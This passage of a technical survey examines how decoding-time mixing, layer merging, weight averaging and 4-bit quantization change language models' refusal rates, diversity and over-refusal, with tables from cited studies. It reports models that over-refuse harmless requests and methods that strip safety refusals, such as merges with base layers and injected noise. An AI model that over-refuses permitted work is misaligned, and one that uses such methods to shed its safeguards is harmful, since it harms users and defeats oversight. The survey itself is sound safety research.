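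Letting the aligned model write the first ten tokens of every answer would probably be safer, but it would reduce variety. Yang, Li and Holtzman found that base models also write less varied text after an opening in an aligned model's style. The refusal gate that Howard and colleagues designed for high temperatures could avoid this loss if BACo replaced high-temperature sampling whenever the gate found no refusal. The base model would then still help write stories and lists, but not the refusals that the gate detects.

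### Decoding-time realignment

In an earlier paper, *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) used geometric mixing to adjust the strength of alignment. They showed that one aligned model and its reference model are enough to find a good value of β, the penalty for drifting from the reference model, without training a new model for each value.

In the formula for the optimum of preference training, an answer's new probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Replacing β with β/λ turns the exponential factor into $\exp(\lambda r/\beta)$, which is the old factor raised to the power λ. Apart from a constant, the old factor is just the ratio of the aligned model's probability to the reference model's, so

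$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left[\frac{\pi_{\beta}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]^{\lambda} = \pi_{\beta}(y\mid x)^{\lambda}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-\lambda}$$

This is a geometric mixture with weight λ on the aligned model, so λ = 0 gives the reference model and λ = 1 gives the aligned model. Setting λ = 1/2 has the same effect as doubling β.

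The formula applies to whole answers, and nobody can compute the probabilities of all possible answers, so Liu and colleagues apply it to one token at a time. For each token, the system adds λ times the aligned model's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference model's and then applies the softmax. This is an approximation because it rescales the probabilities at every token instead of once for the whole answer. In a summarisation test with λ between 0.5 and 10, though, the mixtures performed much like models retrained with the corresponding β.

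The paper illustrates the effect on safety with a single harmful request to Zephyr-7B, a chat model, about making a fake payment card. At λ = 0 the answer contained instructions. At λ = 1/6 it began with a condemnation of the crime but still included a general overview. At λ = 1 the answer was a warning against the idea, and at λ = 10 the warning was becoming incoherent. This fits the calculation above, in which a weight of 1/6 on the aligned model lowers refusal from 99% to about 40%. But one example doesn't show how often each kind of answer occurs, so an operator can't use it to determine which values of λ are safe.

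The reference model in these experiments had usually been through supervised fine-tuning, which may already have taught it some refusals, so a mixture with a raw pretrained model could be less safe at the same λ. Like raising β, realignment weakens refusals as well as making outputs more varied.

Decoding with two models takes twice the time and memory. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training a single model to imitate the mixture, which turns the decoding change into a weight change. An operator would then need a copy of the old weights to restore the original behaviour. Liu and colleagues also tried combining the two models' weights directly, which used less compute but performed worse.

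### Conformative decoding

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, used nearly the same mixture to restore variety. Their method, conformative decoding, applies top-p with a cutoff of 0.95 to the aligned model's probabilities and keeps only the tokens that pass. It then mixes the base and aligned models' logits for those tokens, giving the two models equal weight. The base model can therefore change the relative chances of these tokens but can't add others.

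This order matters in the refusal example. If the aligned model refuses with 99% probability, the refusal alone exceeds the cutoff, so the system discards the compliant option before the base model has any influence, and the combined model always refuses. If the aligned model refuses with 94% probability, both options remain, and the geometric mixture lowers refusal to about 66%, whereas top-p alone would leave it at 94%. So conformative decoding could make firm refusals slightly more reliable and borderline ones much less reliable. A safety test with only blatantly harmful requests would miss this weakness.

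Peeperkorn and colleagues first tried mixing before truncation, which gave more variety but often produced poor text. In the refusal example, it would also lower the chance of refusing from 99% to 83% and leave the compliant option available.

Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the final method on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models wrote 50 stories for each of 53 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, and each prompt came with the first 20 tokens of a human-written story. Variety increased significantly in four of the models, and quality did not fall. For Llama-3.1-8B, the wording of the stories became less varied, perhaps because this model had lost the least variety in post-training. They call the gains modest, as one would expect when the aligned model controls which tokens are available.

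The researchers removed inappropriate and offensive prompts before the experiment, which measured variety and quality. So they had no measured refusal rate to compare with the gains, and the figures of 100% and 66% above come only from the example's arithmetic.

Tests of BACo suggest that routing between the base and aligned models recovers more variety than mixing them. On NoveltyBench, none of the best combinations of diversity and quality came from a method that merges the two models' next-token distributions before sampling. That method differed from conformative decoding, so the result may not apply to a mixture restricted to the aligned model's plausible tokens.

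### Mixing in a safer model

The same arithmetic can strengthen refusals if the second model is safer than the first. *SafeDecoding* (2024) fine-tunes a copy of the original model to refuse more reliably. During the first few tokens of an answer, it takes the candidates that both models rank highly and scores each one with

$$F(y) = P(y) + \alpha\,\big(P_{\text{safe}}(y) - P(y)\big)$$

Here $P$ is the original model's probability, $P_{\text{safe}}$ is that of the safety-tuned copy, and α sets the copy's influence. For α between 0 and 1, the combined probability is a weighted average of the two. If a disguised request lowers the original model's chance of refusing to 0.60 while the copy still refuses with probability 0.99, an α of 0.8 raises the combined probability of refusing to 0.91.

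The system then returns to ordinary decoding, so the copy can't damage the rest of the answer. Because safety training mostly affects the opening of an answer, a short intervention there can have a large effect. For the same reason, it has little effect once a harmful answer has begun.

Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, by Wang and colleagues, uses a small safety-trained model throughout the response. The small model drafts several tokens at a time, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The system measures the share of drafted tokens it accepts in each short block of text. When the share is high, it samples mainly from tokens that both models rank highly and gives the small model a weight of 0.3. When the share is low, it considers any token that either model ranks highly and raises the weight to 0.8. The wider choice allows refusals to which the large model assigns a low probability.

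The group compared several methods on Llama-2-7B-chat. The first column of results in the table gives the share of harmful answers when each answer began with 20 tokens of a harmful reply. The next two give over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound risky, one measured by a judge model and the other by searching for stock phrases. The fine-tuned version had trained on examples that start as harmful replies and turn into refusals.

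| Method | Harmful answers | Over-refusal (judge) | Over-refusal (phrases) | Mathematics score | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.2% | 20.0% | 26.8% | 15.9% | 1.00 |
| SafeDecoding | 34.6% | 28.4% | 65.6% | 14.6% | 1.03 |
| Fine-tuned model | 4.5% | 29.6% | 49.2% | 11.6% | 1.00 |
| Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | 5.8% | 20.8% | 30.4% | 13.7% | 0.89 |

SafeDecoding made no useful difference here, as expected, since it changes only a few tokens near the start. Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding came close to the fine-tuned model with far less over-refusal. It was also faster than the original model because the small model drafted much of the text.

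As a side effect, mathematics scores fell, because the small model, with 1.1 billion parameters, is poor at arithmetic and still has some influence on harmless questions. The drop was larger for the stronger Llama-2-13B-chat, whose score fell from 32.3% to 26.5%. SafeDecoding, whose second model is the same size as the first, lowered that score only to 31.5%.

SafeDecoding's two over-refusal figures are far apart, perhaps because many of its answers begin with an apology but then give the requested help. SafeDecoding increased over-refusal by both measures, and it also did so when Howard and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B.

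Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding used greedy decoding in these tests, so the results don't show how it affects the variety of responses. If the small model tends to refuse in a few stock phrases, mixing it in could make refusals more alike. On harmless requests, the small model has less weight and the choice is restricted to tokens that both models favour, which might also narrow the range of words.

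## Merging the layers of base and aligned models

Merging combines the weights of a base model and an aligned model in advance into a single network of the usual size, which avoids running both models at once. Someone who wants more varied output can take whole layers from each model or average their corresponding weights. Either way, the result is a new model that safety tests of the aligned model don't cover.

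### Aligned layers below, base layers above

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the internal state from the one below, changes it and passes it up, and the model computes its logits from the output of the top layer. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, took the lower layers from an aligned model and the upper layers from its base model. With a split point $i$, layer $k$ of the merged model has the weights

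$$\theta^{(k)}_{\text{merged}} = \begin{cases}\theta^{(k)}_{\text{aligned}} & \text{if } k \le i\\[2pt] \theta^{(k)}_{\text{base}} & \text{if } k > i\end{cases}$$

The method needs no training, and the user controls the balance by moving the split. It is based on a guess that variety in wording depends more on the lower layers and variety in content depends more on the upper ones. If so, using the base model's upper layers should bring back varied content.

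Sumita and colleagues tried every split point in LLaMA 2 (32 layers) and Qwen 2.5 (28 layers), both with about 7 billion parameters. The models translated Japanese into English, summarised articles, wrote stories and continued dialogues. Each task had 500 inputs, and each model wrote ten outputs per input at a temperature of 1.

As the split moved up, variety in content generally fell from the base model's level towards the aligned model's, but it stayed above the aligned model's at almost every split. At some splits, mostly low to middle ones, the wording was more varied than either original model's. The more varied wording may not be an improvement, because disordered text also shares few word sequences with other text, and the researchers measured quality only for translation and summarisation.

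For those two tasks, they compared merging against sampling at temperatures from 0 to 2. They plotted each setting's diversity against its quality and computed the area that each method's points covered beyond a fixed reference point. A larger area means better combinations of diversity and quality. The table gives the areas for diversity of content, in thousandths.

| Model and task | Merging | Base model, varying temperature | Aligned model, varying temperature |
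|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, translation | 17.6 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA 2, summaries | 10.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, translation | 11.5 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, summaries | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Merging was clearly better with LLaMA 2 but only matched the base model with Qwen. The comparison is also biased towards merging, because the researchers didn't use truncation, which keeps text coherent at high temperatures.

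The zeros for the aligned Qwen model are probably due to the prompt format instead. Sumita and colleagues gave every model plain text without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Post-training uses that template, and without it the aligned Qwen did worse than its base model on both tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a merged model compares with an aligned model in normal use.

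They also reversed the order, with base layers below and aligned layers above. For most splits, the wording was less varied than in the original order, which supports the first half of their guess. The evidence for the second half is weaker, because in both orders variety in content moved towards that of whichever model supplied more layers, which could happen even if depth made no difference.

In February 2026, *Not All Layers Need Tuning* introduced a merging method aimed specifically at diversity, although Sumita and colleagues later wrote that no method before theirs had this aim. The method restores one continuous block of an aligned model's layers to their pretrained weights. It selects the block by prompting each candidate model for a random digit or letter from a given range, then measuring how evenly the model spreads probability over the valid answers and how much it assigns to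 invalid ones.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the best block was layers 12 to 17, counting from 0, near the middle of the network. On questions with many correct answers, restoring this block with the chat template on raised the share of those answers that the model found from 20% to 46%. Restoring the same number of layers at the bottom left the share at 20%, and restoring them at the top raised it to 27%. The order was the same for Gemma-2-9B, with 31% for the chosen block, 23% for the top layers and 9% for the bottom. In these two models, the middle layers mattered more for variety than the top ones.

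### Where refusal sits in the network

Neither study measured safety. Sumita and colleagues warn that merged models "may not fully retain the safety behavior" of the aligned ones because the upper layers come from the base model.

A toy model shows how that could happen. Suppose that the lower layers detect a harmful request with strength $v$, the upper layers turn this signal into a refusal with strength $u$, and the log-odds of refusing are $uv - 1.4$. In the aligned model $u$ and $v$ are both 2.45, so it refuses 99% of the time. In the base model both are 0, so it refuses 20% of the time. A merged model with aligned lower layers and base upper layers detects the harm as strongly as the aligned model does, but $uv$ is 0, so it refuses 20% of the time. A merge with base lower layers and aligned upper layers gives the same result. If refusal needs both steps and post-training taught both,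 either merge removes the refusals that post-training added.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) ran a close equivalent of this experiment on real models in *Localizing Safety Alignment*. They copied parts of a safety-trained model into a matching model without safety training and counted how many harmful requests the merged model refused. They kept only requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered, so the two originals would score 100% and 0% respectively. One pair was RealSafe-R1-7B and the reasoning model it came from, and the other was two Llama-3.1-8B models. The table also separates each layer's attention, which moves information between tokens, from its MLP, which processes each token's state individually. The Llama figures combine three sets of 30 requests.

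| Part copied from the safety-trained model | RealSafe: harmful requests refused | RealSafe: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half of the layers | 24% | 4% | 33% |
| Upper half of the layers | 44% | 7% | 2% |
| All attention weights | 8% | 2% | 6% |
| All MLP weights | 61% | 33% | 47% |

The lower-half model has the same layout as Sumita and colleagues' merge with the split in the middle, and it kept only a quarter to a third of the refusals. In the RealSafe pair, the upper half kept more refusals than the lower half, as their warning implies. In the Llama pair, the upper half alone kept almost none. Their warning about base layers at the top is sound, but a merge can also lose refusals because the layers that recognise harm are missing.

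These figures probably overstate the loss on an ordinary set of harmful requests, because base models refuse some of those too. Also, the model merged with RealSafe is a reasoning model, not a purely pretrained one, so the result may not apply exactly to the LLaMA 2 and Qwen 2.5 merges.

When Zong and colleagues copied MLP weights four layers at a time, layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches for the most useful block. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) also points to the middle of the network. It found that harmful requests and harmless lookalikes separate visibly at certain intermediate layers and overlap more in later ones, and it placed the layers most relevant to safety at 12 to 22. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* restored layers 12 to 17 in Llama, which fall inside that range. Layer numbers don't correspond exactly between models, but the layers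 that restore the most variety may be among those that matter for refusal.

A developer also cannot test one split point and assume that neighbouring ones behave similarly. Zong and colleagues added blocks of MLP weights to the RealSafe pair in the best order they found. Refusals out of 100 rose from 13 to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64, then fell to 61 with the last block. In most of their searches, adding safety-trained weights lowered refusal at some point.

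A proper test of depth-based merging would therefore report the harmfulness rate and over-refusal for both original models and at every split point (31 for LLaMA 2 and 27 for Qwen 2.5). It would need to use the chat template, because the aligned model learned to refuse in that format. It would also need to check coherence, since a badly placed split could garble the text. Sumita and colleagues already generated 20,000 outputs at each split, and one answer to each of 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts would add only 600.

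### Averaging the weights

The other main way to merge is to keep all the layers and average every weight:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{aligned}}$$

The formula gives the base model at λ = 0 and the aligned model at λ = 1. It resembles the mixtures of probabilities and logits that BACo's competitors and decoding-time realignment use, but it behaves differently because a network multiplies the effects of its layers. In the toy model, averaging the weights gives $u = v = 2.45\lambda$, so the log-odds of refusing are $6\lambda^2 - 1.4$. At λ = 0.5, the merged model refuses 52% of the time. Averaging the two models' probabilities would give about 60%, and averaging their logits 83%.

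Weight averaging can destroy behaviour that both models share. A second model with $u = v = -2.45$ also refuses 99% of the time, since the two minus signs cancel. Averaging its weights with those of the first model gives $u = v = 0$ and a refusal rate of 20%, whereas averaging their probabilities would leave the rate at 99%. Base and aligned models rarely have this problem to such a degree, because the aligned model's training started from the base model's weights. Performance usually doesn't collapse along the straight line between the weights of two networks related in this way.

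Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, offer this as an interpretation of why merging works, not a full theory. They merged base and aligned versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, mostly by following an arc between the two sets of weights, which gives nearly the same results as a straight average. They mainly studied calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They also found that some merges of Gemma-3-12B gave a better combination of varied and useful answers than either original. The best merge scored 20.4 at predicting how groups of people answer surveys and experiments, compared with 18.2 for the aligned model and 7.7 for the base model.

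Hu and colleagues also ran ToxiGen, a hate speech benchmark on which a higher score means a safer model. The table shows the results for Gemma-3-12B.

| λ | Instructions followed | Calibration error | ToxiGen safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 19.4% | 0.02 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 47.5% | 0.27 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 55.5% | 0.35 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 76.2% | 0.43 | 58.2 |
| 1 (aligned) | 77.1% | 0.53 | 86.4 |

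Moving a tenth of the way towards the base model lowered the instruction-following score by less than one point but the safety score by 28 points. A developer who tested only instruction following would have missed almost all of the damage. Qwen-2.5-7B's safety score fell just as abruptly, from 82.8 to 58.1. At λ = 0.5, Gemma's safety score was no better than the base model's, even though its accuracy on a hard knowledge test was higher than that of either original model.

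Hu and colleagues argue that the base model is a "safety floor", because it is already public and any merge is at least as safe. But all nine of their Qwen merges scored slightly below the base model's 60.3, and averaging weights does not guarantee a score between those of the two originals. Users of a merged chatbot also expect it to behave like an aligned model, so it matters little to them that the base model is public. Scores on a separate test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed with λ, but that test measures a model's knowledge, not whether it will help with harmful requests.

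Refusal may be sturdier than the ToxiGen score. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, an early study of LLaMA-2-7B, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved in small steps from the base model to the chat model and gave each version 80 plainly harmful requests. With the chat template, versions close to the chat model were as safe as the chat model itself. The toy model similarly refuses 97% of the time at λ = 0.9, because a small change in weights barely affects a firm refusal. A less firmly learned behaviour could still change a lot, and these 80 requests wouldn't reveal it.

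The study also shows that both the template and the judge can affect the measured refusal rate. When Peng and colleagues used the chat model's template with the base model, the base model often repeated the template's safety instructions, and their keyword search counted the repetition as refusal.

### Merging safe models with less safe ones

Most merging combines several fine-tuned models, with no base model, to get the skills of each, and some of those models may be unsafe. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues tested popular merging methods in *Model merging and safety alignment: one bad model spoils the bunch* (2024) and found that these methods pass on misalignment along with expertise. But *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024) reported that merging could improve safety and general performance together in multilingual models, so the outcome depends on what goes into the merge.

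The result of a merge depends partly on how far each model has moved from their common starting point. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) made two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. One was trained to refuse disguised harmful requests and refused 88.0% of them. The other was trained to grade how harmful medical prompts were and refused only 0.8% of the disguised requests. Averaging the two models' probabilities equally would give a refusal rate of about 44%, but averaging their weights gave 81.1%, and three other merging methods gave 81.2% to 85.3%.

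The merged model behaved more like the model whose weights had changed more. Refusal training used about 29 times as many examples as the other training and moved each layer's weights four to five times as far. The two changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, so they didn't cancel out, and half of the larger change was enough to keep most refusals. When Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusal data to match the size of the other set, the refusal rate fell to 77.0% for the refusing model and 58.8% for the plain average.

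The merged models could no longer tell degrees of harm apart, however. The grading model put 77.0% of prompts in the right one of four harm levels, but no merge got more than 12.9% right, which is worse than guessing. The merged models also refused more broadly, answering 73% to 81% of harmless requests, compared with 93% for the original Gemma. The merges look successful only when judged by refusal rate alone.

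*BYOL* (2026), which adapts models to languages with little training data, merged Gemma 3 with versions specialised in languages such as Chichewa, giving the Chichewa specialist 60% of the weight. The merged models nearly matched the original on English tests of bias and toxicity, including ToxiGen, while the unmerged specialists did worst. Hu and colleagues saw a much larger loss after moving only 10% towards a base model. One likely reason for the difference is that the specialists in *BYOL* had also been instruction-tuned, so both models in each merge had learned to behave as assistants.

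Some newer methods restrict the merge. *AlignMerge* (2025) limits how far a merged model may move from a safety-trained one. In its examples, models merged without this limit sometimes gave borderline answers to harmful prompts. The model merged with the limit declined to give dangerous procedures, but it did not refuse whole subjects such as protest, as the safety-trained model did.

### Restoring refusals with weight arithmetic

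Merging can also repair a model whose refusals have weakened during fine-tuning. The simplest method is to average the weights from before and after fine-tuning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) found that this reduced the loss of safety and improved performance on the new task, without extra safety data. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only some of the layers.

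Another approach stores the effect of safety training as a difference between two sets of weights and adds it to the damaged model:

$$\theta_{\text{restored}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{safe}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}})$$

Here α sets the size of the correction. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) used this kind of arithmetic, called task arithmetic, to realign fine-tuned models. The correction can be too strong, and *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that existing merging techniques did not resolve the conflict between safety and over-refusal.

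Adding one stored difference to every model assumes that safety lies in about the same direction for all of them. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Snooze, You Lose* using adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model in a field such as medicine or law. They trained each adapter twice, with and without safety examples, so the difference between the two versions was the correction needed to make the unsafe one safe. The corrections for different fields pointed in almost unrelated directions, so one computed for a medical adapter would do little for a legal one.

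Their alternative is a separate network that learns from many such pairs to convert an unsafe adapter's weights into safe ones. Across several model families and eight professional fields, it cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from about 70% to 13% and kept about 88% of the specialist knowledge. It also worked on 12 of 14 adapters from a public repository. Applying the network requires no training data, but each base model needs its own network.

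The adapters in these experiments sat on purely pretrained models, so the translator was adding refusals that the models had never had. Restoring refusals to a fine-tuned chat model may be easier, because some of the original training remains in the weights. The 13% success rate is still far above the 1.4% that Arazzi and colleagues measured when the adapters had safety examples in their training data from the start. A translator can lower the rate by pushing every adapter towards the same generic safe weights, but this also erases the adapters' expertise, which is one cause of the gap. To limit this loss, the system estimates how much correction each part of an adapter needs and applies stronger correction only to the parts that need it.

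## Rounding weights to 4 bits, a change with no new training

When a merged model loses refusals, the cause could be how far its weights moved or in which direction. Quantization helps separate these causes because it changes nearly every weight in the network to save memory rather than to change the model's behaviour. If any small change to the weights could weaken refusal, rounding them should weaken it too, and every method that restores variety in a model's output by changing its weights would share the risk.

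### How rounding changes a weight

Most models store each weight in 16 bits. A 4-bit copy allows each weight only 16 possible values, which shrinks the model to about a quarter of its size, small enough for many laptops and phones. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the rounding rule as

$$Q(w) = s\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w-z}{s}\right)+z$$

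where $s$ is the gap between neighbouring allowed values and $z$ sets where the grid of values starts. Suppose a group of weights runs from −0.15 to 0.15. Sixteen evenly spaced values lie 0.02 apart, so a weight of 0.047 becomes 0.05, and no weight in the group moves by more than 0.01. With 8 bits there are 256 values, and the gap is 17 times smaller.

A quantized model usually has a separate grid for each small group of weights, often 64, so that one very large weight doesn't coarsen the grid for a whole layer. Storing the grids brings a typical 4-bit format to 4.5 bits per weight. The simplest method rounds every weight to the nearest allowed value. Two popular alternatives, AWQ and GPTQ, use sample text to choose values that change the network's outputs less. The program llama.cpp, which many people use to run models at home, has its own formats, including a common 4-bit one called Q4_K_M.

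### The safety basin

Before asking what rounding does to refusal, it helps to know what random changes of various sizes do. Peng and colleagues tested this in 2024 on four chat models from the LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3, Mistral and Vicuna families. They drew a random direction $d$ in the space of all weights and moved each layer $i$ along it:

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \alpha\,\|\theta_i\|\,\frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}$$

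With this scaling, α = 0.1 changes each layer by a tenth of its size. The researchers varied α from −0.5 to 0.5 in small steps and gave each altered model 80 plainly harmful requests.

Near the original weights, the models refused about as reliably as before. Peng and colleagues called this region a safety basin. Beyond it, refusals collapsed almost at once, even though the models still wrote fluent text. Scores on tests of mathematics, history and policy instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually with distance from them.

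The sudden loss of refusals may come partly from the decoding. The researchers used settings equivalent to greedy decoding, so a refusal's lead in logits could shrink from 4 to 0.1 without changing the answer, and a slightly larger change to the weights would then end the refusal. With ordinary sampling, the same models might have lost refusals more gradually.

The basin also depends on the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Peng and colleagues scored each model by averaging its safety margin over many random changes to its weights, where the margin is 100 minus the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. Removing the default system prompt from one version of Mistral lowered its score from 74 to 21.

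In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found that ordinary 4-bit rounding changes a typical weight matrix by about 9% of its size in two small models. That corresponds to an α of about 0.09, well below the 0.5 at which Peng and colleagues found models completely broken. If only the size of the change mattered, rounding would probably leave refusal intact.

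However, the basin is wider in some directions than in others. *AsFT* (2025) found that safety survived much larger changes along the line from an unaligned model to its aligned version than in harmful directions at right angles to that line. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which uses the same framework, warns that one large update can move a model out of the basin where many small ones might keep it inside. The average over random directions is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular change.

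### Noise in the activations

Another way to disturb a network, without changing its weights, is to add random noise to its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added Gaussian noise at every layer and used a separate safety classifier to label the answers to harmful requests. They ran each noise level 12 times. The share of unsafe answers rose from 2% to 32% in Llama-3-8B, from 5% to 31% in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, and from 2% to 16% in Gemma-2-27B. Yi-6B, which already gave unsafe answers to 30% of the requests, rose only to 35%.

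Qwen2.5, by contrast, went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent or empty output as the noise increased, with no level at which it wrote coherent harmful answers. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that its more extensive reinforcement learning ingrained refusal more deeply. That is a guess based on one model, which also differed from its predecessor in architecture and amount of pretraining data.

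These results look worse than the safety basin would suggest, but the researchers searched for noise levels that changed each model's behaviour while leaving its text readable. The results therefore show that such levels exist for most models, not that small disturbances usually do harm. The researchers also added new noise at every step, whereas a rounding error stays the same for the whole answer. Finally, a model that starts with 2% unsafe answers has almost no room to improve, so a disturbance that pushed individual answers equally towards safe and unsafe would still raise the average rate of unsafe answers.

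### Two 4-bit models that changed in opposite directions

Kaya tested whether a real rounding error affects refusal only through its size. The experiment compared three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, with their own 4-bit copies on the same prompts, using greedy decoding and a limit of 128 tokens per answer. Another language model judged whether each answer did what the request asked.

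In one test, the models received 562 harmful requests, each followed by the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, which they had to continue. These tokens were the same for every version of a model. In the other test, the models received 400 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and wrote the whole answer themselves. The table shows the change in harmful or compliant answers, in percentage points, when 4-bit weights replaced the originals.

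| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer already started | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Model starts the answer | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant. Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of disguised requests, down from 45.0%.

An 8-bit copy of each model served as a control. Its weights are so close to the originals that it predicts text almost equally well. Even so, only 7% to 35% of its answers to the started requests matched the original's word for word, and the judge's label changed for 3% to 10% of them. The label changes nearly cancelled out, leaving the overall rates within 1.2 points of the originals. With greedy decoding, a tiny difference in the logits can change one early token and, as a result, the rest of the answer. A changed answer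 to a single prompt is poor evidence of damage, so Kaya relied on the net change across all prompts.

*Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) reports the same kind of cancellation in tests of social bias. Across 50 quantized models, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same.

Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of answers by hand, without knowing which version wrote each answer. By these labels, Qwen2.5-3B's increase was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. This differs from the judge's estimate largely because of answers that reached the length limit, as 85% of the 4-bit Qwen's did. The judge tended to count answers that already contained harmful content, while Kaya also counted those that had clearly begun to provide it. The direction of the change is therefore better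 established than its size.

Llama's 4-bit copy refused more requests written in the style of disguised ones, whether or not they were harmful, so it wasn't better at recognising harm. Its refusal rate on harmless requests in that style rose from 9.5% to 15.2%, but hardly changed on plain harmless requests. The two Qwen models became less prone to over-refusal in some tests. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, refused 19.6% of plain harmless requests after rounding, down from 26.0%. Kaya had not planned the comparison on disguised-style harmless requests in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main tests.

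When Kaya supplied a generic compliant opening for the disguised requests, Llama's drop in compliance almost disappeared (−1.3 points). This fits the idea of shallow alignment, since the rounding reduced compliance mainly when the model chose its own first words.

### Shuffled, random, reversed and scaled errors

To test whether any change of the same size would have had this effect, Kaya took the rounding error $E$, the difference between the rounded weights and the originals, and altered it in three ways. The first shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, so each group kept the same error values in different places. The second replaced the errors with Gaussian noise of the same overall size. The third reversed the sign of every error, so a weight that had been rounded up by 0.003 went down by 0.003 instead. Kaya also made copies with half and twice the real error.

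These copies stored full-precision weights to which Kaya had added the chosen error, not weights in a 4-bit format. As a check, adding the real error in this way reproduced both changes, at +4.8 points for Qwen and −10.7 for Llama. The table shows each model's results on the test where its 4-bit copy had changed.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, answer started | Llama-3.2-3B, own start |
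|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Real error, reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three versions) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random (three versions) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The six shuffled and random errors had an average effect of +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, so a weight change of this size doesn't by itself push either model strongly in one direction. Scaling the real error up or down changed behaviour roughly in proportion. Reversing the error's sign reversed the estimated effect, which wouldn't happen if only the size of the change mattered.

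Half the difference between the real and reversed results is the part of the effect that depends on the sign of the error, and half their sum is the part that doesn't. These are +4.6 and +1.6 points for Qwen, and −7.0 and −3.3 for Llama, so most of the effect in both models came from the direction of the change. The reversed copies did not differ significantly from the originals, but each differed clearly from the copy with the real error.

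But a single random change to the weights can noticeably alter refusal, even if such changes cancel out over many draws. One random error made Llama comply 6.5 points more often, and one shuffled error made it comply 7.3 points less often. All three shuffled errors lowered Llama's compliance, by 4.8 points on average, so some of the model's response may come from features of the error that shuffling preserves. Six draws are too few to tell whether real rounding errors tend to affect refusal more than random ones or Llama's rounding error was just an unlucky draw.

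A developer also could not have found these changes by checking how well the copies predict text. Kaya measured the probability each copy assigned to the original model's answers to harmless prompts. The Llama copy with half the real error assigned each token about 0.5% less probability on average, which few quality checks would catch, but its compliance rate on disguised requests was already 5.8 percentage points lower. Rounding reduced the probabilities much more in Qwen2.5-3B than in Llama, yet Llama's behaviour changed more.

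Other 4-bit formats gave different results with the same models. AWQ raised harmful continuations in Qwen2.5-3B by 4.8 points, close to the effect of ordinary rounding, but hardly affected Llama. GPTQ lowered Llama's compliance by 5.2 points. The llama.cpp format Q4_K_M produced no significant net change in either model, although it changed the labels of 12% to 16% of the prompts.

An internal signal that earlier research had linked to refusal did not give a reliable warning either. In Kaya's measurements, the real error moved this signal in the expected direction in both models, but so did several errors that left behaviour unchanged.

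These results come from three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and those for the false errors come from only two of them, so they can't establish how often 4-bit copies lose refusals. They do show that the size of a weight change is not enough to predict its effect. This matters for merging too, where Hu and colleagues found a large loss of safety after moving weights only a tenth of the way towards the base model, a direction that is far from random.

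### Rounding and temperature together

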